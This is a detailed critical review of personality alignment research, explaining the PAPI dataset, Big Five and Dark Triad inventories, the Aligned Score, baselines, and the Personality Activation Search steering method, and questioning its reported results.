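# Matching an AI assistant's personality to the user's own trait profile

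## Personality inventories, trait profiles and three ways to fit an assistant to them

Personality alignment is the practice of adjusting a language model to fit one person's answers on a personality questionnaire. The person rates how well short statements such as "Worry about things" or "Love large parties" describe them, and a developer uses the ratings to change how the model responds to that person. In *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in this sense, along with PAPI (Personality Alignment with Personality Inventories), a dataset of answers from about 325,000 people. They expect personality alignment to raise users' satisfaction, trust and engagement.

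Developers usually train an assistant on many people's pooled judgements of which of two replies is better, then give everyone the same assistant. Pooling hides the differences in what people want. Fitting each assistant to its own user is one answer, but an assistant that resembles its user may not serve that user well. A methodical person may well like a methodical assistant, though it is much less obvious that an anxious person needs an anxious one.

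### The Big Five and how an inventory measures them

Personality researchers most often describe people with five broad traits, known as the Big Five or the Five Factor Model. Openness covers imagination and an interest in art and ideas. Conscientiousness covers order, diligence and self-control. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy, and agreeableness covers trust, cooperation and sympathy. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood. Kajonius and Johnson (2019), in *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, describe traits as regularities in what people think, feel and do, and report that they are fairly stable over a lifetime and about half heritable.

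A personality inventory is a standard questionnaire that turns self-ratings into scores on such traits. The one that matters most here is the IPIP-NEO-120. In *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, Johnson (2014) shortened it from the IPIP-NEO-300, a free 300-statement inventory by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. The longer version measures each trait through six narrower facets, with ten statements per facet. Orderliness and cautiousness, for instance, are facets of conscientiousness. Johnson kept four of the ten statements for each of the thirty facets, which leaves 120 statements, or 24 per trait. Anyone who has completed the long version has therefore also answered every statement in the short one.

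Respondents rate how well each statement describes them on a five-point scale, which runs from "Very Inaccurate" (1) to "Very Accurate" (5) in PAPI and from "almost never" to "almost always" in Kajonius and Johnson's account. Some statements point away from the trait. Agreeing with "Leave a mess in my room" is evidence against orderliness, so the scorer reverses the answer by subtracting it from 6. Take an invented user, Ruth, who is tidy and keeps to herself. Her answers on two of Johnson's facets might look like this:

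| Statement | Facet | Ruth's answer | Reversed? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like to tidy up | Orderliness | 5 | no | 5 |
| Often forget to put things back in their proper place | Orderliness | 1 | yes | 5 |
| Leave a mess in my room | Orderliness | 2 | yes | 4 |
| Leave my belongings around | Orderliness | 2 | yes | 4 |
| Love large parties | Gregariousness | 1 | no | 1 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | Gregariousness | 2 | no | 2 |
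| Prefer to be alone | Gregariousness | 5 | yes | 1 |
| Avoid crowds | Gregariousness | 4 | yes | 2 |

Ruth scores 18 on orderliness and 6 on gregariousness, on scales that run from 4 to 20. Averaging the six facets of each trait gives five trait scores, which make up her trait profile. If her other conscientiousness and extraversion facets follow the same pattern, she is high in conscientiousness and low in extraversion. "High" and "low" are relative to other people who took the inventory, so a score of 18 means little unless we know what most respondents score.

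Reversed statements are meant to detect people who agree with everything. Johnson did not insist on balancing them with the other statements, because he saw little convincing evidence that yea-saying distorts personality scores, and the IPIP-NEO-120 is unbalanced as a result. Three quarters of the extraversion statements point towards the trait, but only 29% of the agreeableness statements do. A respondent who ticked "Very Accurate" 120 times would therefore score 16 on extraversion and below 9 on agreeableness, and would appear sociable and rather unpleasant purely because of the wording. This matters when the inventory is given to a language model, since a model that tends to agree with statements would get a misleading profile in the same way.

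Two more cautions apply to profiles in general. First, a trait score hides differences between its facets. In a sample of 320,128 Americans, Kajonius and Johnson found that assertiveness, officially a facet of extraversion, was more closely related to conscientiousness. Ruth may dread parties and still be quick to take charge of a project, and an assistant that knew only her extraversion score would miss this. Second, a profile is a self-description. When Johnson compared 160 people's scores on the short version with ratings by acquaintances, the correlation averaged .37 across the five traits, which is moderate agreement. He also advises against basing important decisions about individuals on the short facet scales.

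### The Short Dark Triad

The Big Five barely measure malice directly, so PAPI also includes a second, smaller set of answers to the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire that the psychologists Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus published in 2014. It measures the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. According to *Adaptation of the Short Dark Triad (SD3) to Spanish Adolescents*, researchers group these traits because all three involve self-promotion, emotional coldness, duplicity and aggressiveness. *Psychometric Properties of the Slovak Version of Short Dark Triad* reports that Jones and Paulhus wrote 41 candidate statements and dropped the 14 that did not correspond to exactly one trait, leaving 27, nine per trait.

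The Machiavellianism statements cover planning, manipulation, cynicism and protecting one's reputation. The narcissism statements cover grandiosity and exhibitionism ("I have been compared to famous people"), and the psychopathy statements cover callousness and antisocial behaviour ("Payback needs to be quick and nasty"). Respondents again answer on a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". These traits vary among ordinary people, and a high score is not a diagnosis.

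The questionnaire is an awkward test case for personality alignment. A model that closely matches a vengeful person's answers has been fitted successfully, but few people would call it a better assistant.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set during training. When someone types a message, the model combines the text with the weights to compute more numbers, called activations, layer by layer. It uses these to produce a reply one word or word fragment at a time. A developer who wants to fit a model to Ruth can change the text, the weights or the activations.

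In prompting, the developer adds information about Ruth to the model's input before the conversation starts. This can be her raw inventory answers, a method called few-shot prompting, or a paragraph describing someone with her scores. Prompting costs almost nothing and works with commercial models whose internals outside developers can't access. However, models differ in how faithfully they follow such descriptions.

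Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a small set of examples until its behaviour shifts. Zhu and colleagues tried two ways of fine-tuning a model to match an individual person. The first pairs each answer the person gave with its opposite, such as "Very Accurate" with "Very Inaccurate", and training makes the person's answer more likely than the opposite. In the second, the model answers an inventory statement and receives a penalty equal to the distance between its answer and the person's. Both need a separate training run for every user, which is tolerable for a few hundred test subjects but expensive for millions of customers.

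Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, and leaves its weights alone. The developer first looks for a direction in the activations that separates one kind of behaviour from another, such as agreeing with a statement from disagreeing with it. During the conversation, the program adds a vector along that direction at chosen points in the network, replacing the original activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. If α is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the output can become garbled. Personality Activation Search, which Zhu and colleagues published with PAPI, uses this approach and stores only about a thousand extra numbers. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so an outside developer cannot apply it to a closed commercial system.

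### Imitation, mirroring and accommodation

None of these techniques defines a good fit. Suppose Ruth writes that a colleague has invited her to an industry dinner on Thursday and that she has a report due on Friday, then asks whether she should go. Three assistants could use the same profile of her in different ways, and each could be described as fitted to her.

One answers, "No. I'd rather finish the report, and I never enjoy those dinners anyway." This is imitation, in which the model answers as the user would. It is useful if Ruth wants a draft of her reply to the colleague, or if a researcher wants to predict how people like her would respond to a survey. It is also easy to check, because one can ask Ruth and compare. But imitation is close to worthless as advice, since it only repeats the opinion she already holds.

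The second reply reads: "The report comes first. I would decline today, in two lines, and keep Thursday evening clear." This is mirroring, in which the assistant speaks as itself but shows the user's traits. It is brisk, orderly and not much drawn to company. One could check for mirroring by giving the assistant the inventory and comparing its profile with Ruth's, or by asking her whether the assistant seems similar to her. The traits also affect the advice, because an assistant built to be as unsociable as Ruth will tend to see little value in a dinner.

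A third assistant might suggest that Ruth go if she needs to meet someone there, finish the draft on Wednesday, arrive early while the room is quiet and leave after an hour. It could say so in a warm and talkative style unlike hers. This approach is accommodation, in which the assistant adapts its help to the user's traits without having to share them. It treats her conscientiousness and her dislike of crowds as facts to plan around. Success is harder to measure here because there is no answer key. An evaluator would have to find out whether Ruth was better off, or at least whether she thought so afterwards.

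The three ways of fitting an assistant can produce similar behavior for Ruth, who is tidy, but they differ for a user high in neuroticism. An imitating assistant voices the user's worry, a mirroring assistant worries alongside the user, and an accommodating assistant would probably stay calm and deal with the worry. So a finding that one way works is weak evidence for the other two.

The choice is also independent of the technique, at least in principle. A developer can put the same 120 answers after the instruction "reply as this person", "you have these traits" or "the user has these traits", and the model will respond differently in each case. With fine-tuning, the training examples determine the result. A model trained to reproduce Ruth's own questionnaire answers learns to imitate her, even if its developers intended something else.

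### How the term came about

The idea of fitting a model to one person's preferences is older than PAPI and did not at first involve personality tests. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) varied a reply's level (for a schoolchild or a doctoral student), length (concise or exhaustive) and tone (friendly or unfriendly), which gives eight combinations. They trained a separate copy of a model for each of the six options. Users stated which options they wanted, such as expert, concise and friendly replies, and the weights of the three matching copies were averaged into a single model. Zhu and colleagues credit this work with "the similar term 'personality alignment'", but the phrase Jang and colleagues used was "personalized alignment".

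Jang and colleagues also found a drawback to matching preferences. When judges compared replies by the declared preferences, the merged models won about 55% of comparisons on average, both with GPT-4 as judge and with 24 crowdworkers. Describing the preferences in the prompt won 52% with GPT-4 and 45% with the crowdworkers. But when GPT-4 judged which reply was better in general, the model trained conventionally on pooled preferences came first, and the prompted one fell well behind. The test was small (50 questions, one model of modest size, and simulated users whose preferences were assigned by the experimenters), so the percentages deserve little weight. Still, it shows a difference between matching a user's stated taste and giving good answers.

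Zhu and colleagues used personality inventories instead of declared preferences. An inventory takes only ten to twenty minutes, rests on decades of psychometric work and yields answers that anyone can score a model against. Zhu and colleagues' aim differs from that of work such as *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on 100,000 dialogues to display chosen levels of the Big Five traits. The training used no individual user's profile, so each model has the same personality for everyone who talks to it.

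The move to inventories did not settle which kind of fit was meant. Zhu and colleagues define personality alignment as matching an individual's "unique preferences and priorities", which sounds like accommodation, and in the same sentence as "mirroring their behavior, thinking, and decision-making", which is imitation. They also say that replies should "resonate with the user's traits", which could describe any of the three kinds of fit, and later that the model should "match or mimic" the person's characteristics. Their examples of customers who value politeness and others who value efficiency concern accommodation, since an impatient customer wants quick service and gains nothing from an impatient clerk. Their main test, however, measures imitation. The model fills in inventory statements and is scored by how far its answers are from the person's own. A model could do very well on this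 test without being useful to that person.

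## The PAPI dataset and what its score measures

To judge a good score on PAPI, readers need to know whose answers the model had to match, whether it had already seen some of them, and how well it could have scored without any information about the person.

### Where the answers come from

PAPI combines two separate groups of volunteers. The larger group, 307,313 people, answered Big Five statements, and 18,192 others took the Short Dark Triad on openpsychometrics.org. The dataset doesn't link people across the two groups, so it can't be used to test whether a model that fits someone's extraversion would also fit that person's narcissism.

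The Big Five group is young and mostly American. Zhu and colleagues report 185,149 female respondents (60%) and 122,164 male ones, aged 10 to 99 and averaging 25. About 77% are under 30, and the largest age band is 10 to 20. The USA has 212,625 of the respondents (69%), and Canada, the UK and Australia together have another 16%. The respondents were unpaid. People who volunteer to rate themselves on 300 statements are probably more curious about their own personality than most, and they may not be typical of the people who use AI assistants.

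Zhu and colleagues say these people took the tests between 1998 and 2019, but the end date is doubtful. Johnson had already reported an internet sample of exactly 307,313 people in May 2014, and *Supplementary materials to "Assessing the structure of the Five Factor Model"* (Kajonius and Johnson, 2019) lists a public data file with the same number of cases. The matching count strongly suggests that PAPI uses this file. If so, nobody in it took the tests after early 2014. The archive published the file in 2019, which may explain the later date.

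Judging by the same archive entry, PAPI's "120 answers" per subject were most likely picked out of that subject's 300 answers to the longer questionnaire, not collected in a separate sitting. Zhu and colleagues write that their subjects completed both the IPIP-NEO-120 and the IPIP-NEO-300, but the file that Kajonius and Johnson describe holds answers to the 300-statement version only, and a different file holds 619,150 cases for the short version. Using answers from a single sitting makes prediction easier than it would be in use, because a subject's bad mood that day or habit of ticking the extreme boxes affects both the answers used for fitting and the answers used for testing. An assistant has to suit its user months after it is fitted, and PAPI has no data on that.

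Online questionnaires also attract careless answers. From an earlier online sample of 23,994 response sets, Johnson removed about a tenth because they were duplicates, seemed inattentive, or had too many missing or inconsistent answers. If he screened the 307,313 the same way, the data are cleaner, but the remaining people answer more consistently than the public and are therefore somewhat easier to predict.

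### What the model has to predict

A developer runs the Big Five and Dark Triad parts separately. For the Big Five, the developer fits the model to one person's answers on the IPIP-NEO-120, then has it predict that person's answers on the IPIP-NEO-300. For the Dark Triad, the developer fits the model on 18 of the 27 statements, six per trait, and tests it on the other nine, three per trait.

Each prompt gives the model a statement about itself, such as "You trust others", and asks a multiple-choice question about how accurately the statement describes "you". For a model fitted to Ruth, the correct answer is the one Ruth chose.

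The way Johnson built the short inventory also affects how hard the task is. To cut each facet from ten statements to four, he repeatedly dropped the one that correlated least with the others, then swapped out a few for other reasons. So the four statements used for fitting are, with some exceptions, those that best track the whole set of ten, and the model has to predict the other six. For adventurousness, the last four included both "Dislike changes" and "Don't like the idea of change". Because these were nearly the same, Johnson replaced the second with "Prefer variety to routine". The replaced statement is still in the long inventory, so a model fitted on a person's answer to "Dislike changes" can be tested on "Don't like the idea of change". Predicting that answer depends more on recognizing that the two statements are similar than on understanding the person's character.

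This suggests a simple baseline that needs no language model. Ruth's four orderliness answers average 4.5 once her answers to statements against order are reverse-scored, so a spreadsheet could predict that she will strongly endorse every other statement in favour of order and reject every statement against it. Zhu and colleagues report no comparison with such a baseline, so we can't tell how much their fitted models learned about a person beyond what simple averaging would give.

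### The Aligned Score

The Aligned Score is the average distance between the model's answers and the person's. Zhu and colleagues define it for each trait *d* as

Aligned Score(*d*) = (1/*M*) Σᵢ [ (1/*N*) Σₖ | *f*(model's answer to *k*) − *f*(person *i*'s answer to *k*) | ]

Here *M* is the number of people in the test, *N* is the number of test statements on trait *d* for person *i*, and *k* runs over those statements. The function *f* turns an answer into its number on the five-point scale. The inner sum gives one person's average gap, and the outer sum averages over people. The resulting Aligned Score lies between 0 and 4, and despite the name, a higher score means worse alignment.

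Take one person and four invented statements on a single trait. The last three columns repeat the calculation as if all four statements pointed away from the trait, so that the scorer subtracts every answer from 6:

| Statement | Person | Model | Gap | Person, reversed | Model, reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
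| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 3, and 3 divided by 4 is 0.75. Reversing the answers matters a lot for a trait profile, but it doesn't change the Aligned Score, because |(6 − *a*) − (6 − *b*)| equals |*a* − *b*|.

Reverse scoring cancels out only if the program reverses both the person's answers and the model's, or neither. If a data file stores a person's answers already reversed and the program compares them with a model's unreversed ones, a perfect match on "Very Accurate" becomes a gap of 4. There is some reason to check for this in PAPI, because the average trait scores that Zhu and colleagues report for the whole dataset all lie close to the midpoint of 3, from 2.92 for agreeableness to 3.21 for extraversion. Averages like these would appear if someone had averaged the answers without reversing any, because answers to statements worded for a trait would then offset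 answers to statements worded against it. Agreeableness, which has few statements worded in its favour in the short inventory, has the lowest average, and extraversion, which has many, has the highest. This is only a guess from the pattern, and people's true averages may be near 3.

Matching a user's answers is also different from matching their trait profile. Suppose a user loves large parties (5) but hardly talks to anyone there (1), while the model answers 1 and 5. Both average 3 on these two statements, so their extraversion looks identical, but the Aligned Score is 4, the worst possible. Conversely, a model that answers one point too sociably on every statement gets a respectable-looking 1.0, even though it describes a noticeably more outgoing person. The score doesn't reflect the direction of errors, so a model with a consistent bias can score the same as one that is a little off in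 both directions.

### What a model could score without knowing the person

A score of 0.9 is hard to judge without a baseline. The simplest baseline is a model that answers "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" (3) to everything. It is off by 0 when the person ticked 3, by 1 for a 2 or 4, and by 2 for a 1 or 5. So its Aligned Score equals the share of 2s and 4s plus twice the share of 1s and 5s.

If people used all five options equally often, that would be 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 per trait, or 6.0 summed over the Big Five. Zhu and colleagues report neither a constant-answer comparison nor how often people chose each option, so the true figure is unknown. The table calculates the figure for three invented distributions, along with the score of a model that picks options at random, without using any PAPI data.

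| Share of answers 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | Always "3", per trait | Always "3", five traits | Random choice, per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20% | 1.20 | 6.0 | 1.60 |
| 10 / 25 / 30 / 25 / 10% (mild answers) | 0.90 | 4.5 | 1.46 |
| 30 / 15 / 10 / 15 / 30% (emphatic answers) | 1.50 | 7.5 | 1.74 |

The first version of the paper, from 2024, gives five-trait totals that can be compared with these numbers. On the smaller of two Llama models, Zhu and colleagues report 4.41 for Personality Activation Search, 5.96 for few-shot prompting, and between 7.03 and 7.62 for a written personality description and two kinds of fine-tuning. If answers were evenly spread, few-shot prompting would do about as well as always answering "3", and the last three methods would do worse. If they were mild, even the best method would only match a model with no information about the user.

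The version published at ICLR 2025 adds the three Dark Triad traits to the total, so its totals are not comparable with earlier ones. The same method on the same model goes from 4.41 to 8.89 only because the total covers eight traits rather than five. If answers were evenly spread, the constant answer would score 9.6 over eight traits.

A model that always answers "3" is never more than 2 points away from anyone's answer, so a score above 2.0 is worse than that constant answer, however people's answers are distributed. Several of the Dark Triad results are above 2.0. For example, few-shot prompting, which gave the smaller Llama model 18 of a person's answers, scored 2.03 on narcissism.

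A stricter comparison would use the most typical answer to each statement. Most people probably agree that they keep their promises, so a model that predicts common answers can score well on everyone without any information about the individual. One way to control for this would be to fit the model to Ruth and also score it against a stranger's answers. If the two scores were close, the model would have learned what people are like in general and little about Ruth.

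### Statements the model may already have seen

The 120 statements used for fitting make up 40% of the IPIP-NEO-300. If the Aligned Score covers all 300, it partly measures recall of the statements used for fitting.

Zhu and colleagues address this in a second test, in which the model writes short scenes instead of ticking boxes. They leave out the 120 statements used for fitting from that test. For the Aligned Score, they mention no such exclusion and refer only to the statements on each trait in "the test section". Whether the score also leaves out the 120 statements is unclear from their description, but anyone can check using their released code and data.

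The difference could be large. Without predicting anything, a program could return the person's own answer for each of the 120 known statements and "3" for the 180 others. If answers were evenly spread, it would score 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 per trait, or 3.6 over all five traits, which beats every method in the paper.

The published results hint that the score probably leaves out the statements whose answers the model was given. With a person's 120 answers in its prompt, GPT-4o had a total gap of 4.42 across the five traits, or an average of 0.88 per trait. Copying answers from the prompt is easy for such a model. If GPT-4o had copied all 120 correctly and the score had included them, its average gap on the other 180 statements would have to be about 1.47, which is worse than always answering "3" when the true answers are evenly spread. A model that has read 120 closely related answers is unlikely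 to do that badly. The argument is indirect, and it would fail if GPT-4o was bad at copying the answers.

The Dark Triad part does not have this problem, because its 18 fitting statements are separate from its nine test statements. But with only three test statements per trait, one unusual answer changes a person's score on that trait a lot, and the totals are steady only because they are averaged over 300 people.

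### The 300 test people

Fitting a model to each of 307,313 people would take too long, so Zhu and colleagues tested on 300. They used K-means clustering, which sorts people into a chosen number of groups so that each person is as close as possible to their group's average. They made 300 groups, averaging about a thousand people each, and took the person nearest the centre of each group. They chose another 300 from the 18,192 Dark Triad respondents in the same way.

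The Big Five test set's trait averages are within 0.03 of the full dataset's, and 79% of its members are under 30. Women and girls make up 68% of the test set (203 of 300), compared with 60% of the full dataset.

Resembling the whole on average is a weak requirement, though. A group's centre is an average over many people, which cancels out individual oddities, so the person nearest to it probably has few. People at the edges of the groups, with unusual combinations of traits or inconsistent answers, are left out of the test set. The nearest person also probably gives fairly moderate answers, since averages are seldom extreme, so always answering "3" would score better on the test set than on the public. But every group counts equally whatever its size, so small clusters of unusual people are still represented.

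In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues break the results down by age, sex and country, which allows a rough check on whether such people are easier to fit. They apparently used people from the rest of the data. The table gives their scores for Personality Activation Search, with the sum of the five traits in the last column. The test-set row is for the smaller Llama model.

| Group | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness | Sum |
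|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set (300 people) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 4.41 |
| Male | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 6.37 |
| Female | 1.53 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.63 | 1.26 | 7.13 |
| Age 10–20 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 6.15 |
| Age 30–40 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.04 | 5.64 |
| Age 40–50 | 1.48 | 1.27 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 7.03 |
| USA | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 5.77 |
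| Singapore | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 5.37 |
| Netherlands | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.68 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 7.08 |

This method scores worse on every demographic group than on the test set. The appendix gives 130 scores for it (six age bands, two sexes and 18 countries, each on five traits), and the lowest is 1.00, whereas the highest of the five test-set scores is 0.98. For many groups, the five scores add up to more than 6.0, which is what a constant answer scores on evenly spread data. Few-shot prompting also does worse, from 5.96 on the test set to 8.51 for male and 9.90 for female respondents. Since two quite different methods both do worse, the most likely explanation is that the people in these groups are harder to fit.

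A different model or setting could also raise the scores, and Zhu and colleagues don't state which model they used for these breakdowns. They also give no group sizes, and the breakdowns by sex and age are inconsistent. The data record everyone as male or female, so the overall average should fall between the scores for the two sexes, 6.37 and 7.13. But the two youngest age bands, which contain 77% of the people, score 6.15 and 6.03. Even if everyone older scored as badly as the worst band, the overall average would be about 6.3. The breakdowns must therefore rest on different samples, perhaps small ones.

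Without group sizes, we can't tell cultural differences from noise, so most of the differences between groups are best ignored. Zhu and colleagues connect low scores in China, Malaysia and Singapore with an East Asian emphasis on collective responsibility, and they also see fit gradually worsening after age 40. But fit is worst in the 40–50 band, and the 60–70 band's scores sum to 6.17, practically the same as the teenagers'.

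The gap between the test set and all the groups, however, is large and always in the same direction. If it is real, the headline scores describe people who are typical of their kind. These users have the least to gain from a personalized assistant, since one trained on pooled preferences should already suit them fairly well. The case for fitting an assistant to one person is strongest when that person doesn't resemble others, and the way the test set was built tends to leave such people out.

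### Refused questions and multiple-choice answers

GPT-4o refused to answer about 20% of the questions, particularly those touching on self-awareness or consciousness. Many chatbots are trained to deny having feelings, so a question about how accurately "Often feel blue" describes "you" invites a denial. Zhu and colleagues left the refused questions out of the calculation. They made the Llama models begin every reply with "Option", which steers them towards choosing an answer.

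So GPT-4o's score covers about four fifths of the statements, while the Llama models' scores cover them all. If each refusal counted as a "3", GPT-4o's five-trait total would rise from 4.42 to about 4.7, again assuming evenly spread answers. That change is small, but the first version of the paper claimed a win over GPT-4o of only 0.01. Leaving out refusals also hides failures, because a model that declines to say it feels blue has failed to imitate a person who does.

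Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may miss much of what happens in ordinary conversation, and that fixed options keep people from expressing nuance. They consider the problem partly solved because the statements cover a wide range of situations. That range helps, but the answers still show only how people describe themselves, and someone who rates "Remain calm under pressure" as very accurate can be wrong about how they behave.

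The scene-writing test shows how hard it can be to match a written scene to a questionnaire answer. The model receives a statement and describes a situation, what it would do, and what it would think and feel. GPT-4o then grades the scene from 1 to 6 by how well it matches the person's answer. In one example, the statement was "Would never cheat on my taxes", and the person had ticked "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate". The model wrote about someone short of money who is tempted to fudge the figures, remembers a friend's audit and files an honest return. GPT-4o gave it a 2 because the scene was too firmly honest for a neutral answer. But GPT-4o had only the ticked answer to judge by, and a person who ticks the middle box might be torn, might not care, or might never have thought about it, each of which would call for a different scene.

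## Personality Activation Search and the methods it was compared with

Personality Activation Search (PAS) had the lowest total error of the methods Zhu and colleagues tried on the two open Llama models they tested. How much this result matters depends on how PAS works and how strong the other methods were.

### From questionnaire answers to a steering vector

PAS acts on attention heads. In a model such as Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights, every layer contains a set of these heads. Each head combines information from the earlier words of a text into a short list of numbers, and the layer adds the results from all its heads to a running total, *x*, which goes on to the next layer. For layer *l*:

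*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + Σₕ *Q*ₕ Attₕ(*P*ₕ *x*ₗ)

*P*ₕ reduces the running total to the size head *h* works with, Attₕ is the head's calculation, and *Q*ₕ converts the result back to full size. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and each outputs 128 numbers.

To fit the model to Ruth, the developer first turns each of her 120 statements into a short question that presents the statement as a description of "you" and asks "Do you agree?" The developer makes one copy ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No", runs all 240 texts through the model, and records every head's output.

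Next, the developer trains a probe for each head. A probe is a very simple classifier that tries to tell the two kinds of text apart from that head's output alone:

*p*(*x*ₕ) = sigmoid(⟨*θ*ₕ, *x*ₕ⟩)

Here *x*ₕ is the head's 128 numbers and *θ*ₕ is a list of 128 weights that the probe learns. The angle brackets mean that the two lists are multiplied item by item and the products added up. The sigmoid function converts the sum into a probability. The probe learns from 60% of the texts (144), and the developer tests it on the other 40% (96). If it does well on the test, the head carries information about the answer. The developer keeps the *K* heads with the best probes and rescales each *θ*ₕ to length 1, so that it gives only a direction.

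This selection is noisy. A head with no relevant information would still classify about half of the 96 texts correctly, and some such heads would do better by luck. If all 1,024 heads were useless, about 27 would reach 60% accuracy by chance, more than the 24 that PAS keeps. The best heads presumably score much higher than 60%, but Zhu and colleagues report no accuracies for the heads they kept.

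Once Ruth is using the model, the program adds a vector to the output of each chosen head and leaves the others alone:

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*ₗ + Σₕ *Q*ₕ [ Attₕ(*P*ₕ *x*ₗ) + *α* *σ*ₕ ]

Zhu and colleagues call *σ*ₕ "the standard vectors along the normalized direction". This probably means the direction *θ*ₕ multiplied by how much the head's output normally varies along it, so *α* is measured in units of that variation. Suppose a head's output were only two numbers, (0.2, −0.1), with direction (0.6, 0.8) and normal variation 0.1. With *α* = 4, the program adds 0.4 times the direction, giving (0.44, 0.22). This raises the probe's sum from 0.04 to 0.44 and its probability from 51% to 61%. The program makes this kind of adjustment at every chosen head for every word the model writes.

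The last step is to choose *α*. A program tries values between 0 and 10, measures the error for each, and keeps narrowing the range around the best ones:

Optimal *α* = argmin over *α* ∈ [0, 10] of *f*(*α*)

In the first version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues explain that the upper limit is 10 because the model's calculations tend to overflow above it. They also note that the search suits functions with a single peak or trough, but they don't show that the error has this shape. They describe *f* as the "negative aggregate score" to be minimized, which must be a slip, because taken literally it would pick the worst *α*.

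It is less clear which answers the search uses. Zhu and colleagues refer to "the lowest mean Score", and they define that score on the test statements. If the search used the test answers, PAS had an advantage, because one setting per person was tuned on the same answers used to evaluate it. If the search used only the 120 fitting answers, PAS had no such advantage.

### Where the user's graded answers come in

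Most of this procedure comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a method for making models more truthful. It takes question-and-answer pairs labelled correct or incorrect, finds the attention heads and directions that separate the two, and shifts the activations towards the correct side while the model runs. Zhu and colleagues consider its large, fixed shift too coarse for fitting individuals. Their main change is to search for the size of the shift. They did not run the older method as a baseline, so it is hard to say how much the search adds.

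The other change has to be in the labels, but the paper's account of them is hard to follow. Zhu and colleagues write that, of the two copies of each statement, the one ending in "Yes" is the positive example and the one ending in "No" is the negative. Taken literally, this gives every user the same 240 texts with the same labels, and therefore the same probes, heads and directions. Only *α* would differ between users. Since the search doesn't let *α* go below zero, PAS could then only make a model more or less inclined to agree. It could hardly match someone like Ruth, who agrees that she likes to tidy up and denies that she loves large parties.

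More plausibly, the user's own answers set the labels, and the caption to the paper's diagram of the method mentions the subject's answers as an input. For "Love large parties", which Ruth rejected, the "No" copy would then be the positive one, and PAS would be the truthfulness method with "true" replaced by "true of Ruth". But "Yes" and "No" can't represent five grades. "Very Accurate" and "Moderately Accurate" would both become "Yes", even though the Aligned Score penalizes a model for answering 5 when the person answered 4. It is unclear what "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" would become.

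The grades may enter the method again through *α*. In a separate test with human judges, Zhu and colleagues set *α* from how far each judge's trait scores were from the population average, not by the search described above. In another test, they set it to −1, outside the search range, to make a model less conscientious. This would make sense if each trait had its own direction and its own *α*, and they do mention searching "across multiple personality dimensions". But the formula has only one *α* and no separate terms for traits. Their released code should show how *α* is set, but anyone rebuilding PAS from the paper alone would have to guess.

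A method with one direction per trait fits a trait profile, so two users with the same five scores get the same assistant. If PAS learns from the individual answers, it could in principle also pick up that someone dreads parties but likes to take charge.

### Results on the questionnaire

Zhu and colleagues compared PAS with ten other methods. Four are already familiar: few-shot prompting, the Personality Prompt (a description that Llama-3-70B writes from the answers), direct preference optimization (DPO) with the opposite answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) with the distance penalty. The last two are forms of fine-tuning.

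Four more methods are standard ways of training on examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA freezes them and trains small added matrices, and Q-LoRA does the same but stores the frozen weights in compressed form. Prompt-tuning trains only a short sequence of artificial input placed before the text.

Zhu and colleagues adapted Personalized Soups and Prompt-MORL from Jang and colleagues' work on declared preferences. For Personalized Soups, they trained separate models for high and low levels of each Big Five trait, plus a medium level for the Dark Triad traits, and merged them using the person's trait scores as weights. Prompt-MORL uses a shared reward model for training and includes the person's trait levels in the prompt.

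The table gives total Aligned Scores, where lower is better, for the models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The Big Five totals for Personalized Soups and Prompt-MORL are sums of the trait scores that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Method | Big Five, 8B | Eight traits, 8B | Big Five, 70B | Eight traits, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | 4.41 | 8.89 | 4.74 | 9.21 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4.89 | – | – | – |
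| LoRA | 4.94 | – | – | – |
| Personalized Soups | 4.98 | 9.66 | 5.21 | 10.04 |
| Q-LoRA | 5.04 | – | – | – |
| Prompt-tuning | 5.15 | – | – | – |
| Prompt-MORL | 5.35 | 10.88 | 5.77 | 10.67 |
| Few-shot prompting | 5.96 | 11.15 | 5.21 | 9.94 |
| Personality Prompt | 7.03 | 12.25 | 7.12 | 12.18 |
| DPO | 7.45 | 12.97 | 7.21 | 12.30 |
| PPO | 7.62 | 13.27 | 7.54 | 12.92 |

(One entry is off. The eight trait scores printed for Prompt-MORL on the smaller model add up to 10.69, not 10.88.)

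PAS comes first in every column, but it leads full fine-tuning, the best of the training methods, by only 0.48 points summed over five traits, or about 0.1 per trait on a five-point scale. Zhu and colleagues write that PAS beats the four ordinary training methods on all five traits, but their numbers contradict this. On neuroticism, where lower scores are better, PAS scores 0.98 and all four score below it, including Q-LoRA at 0.85.

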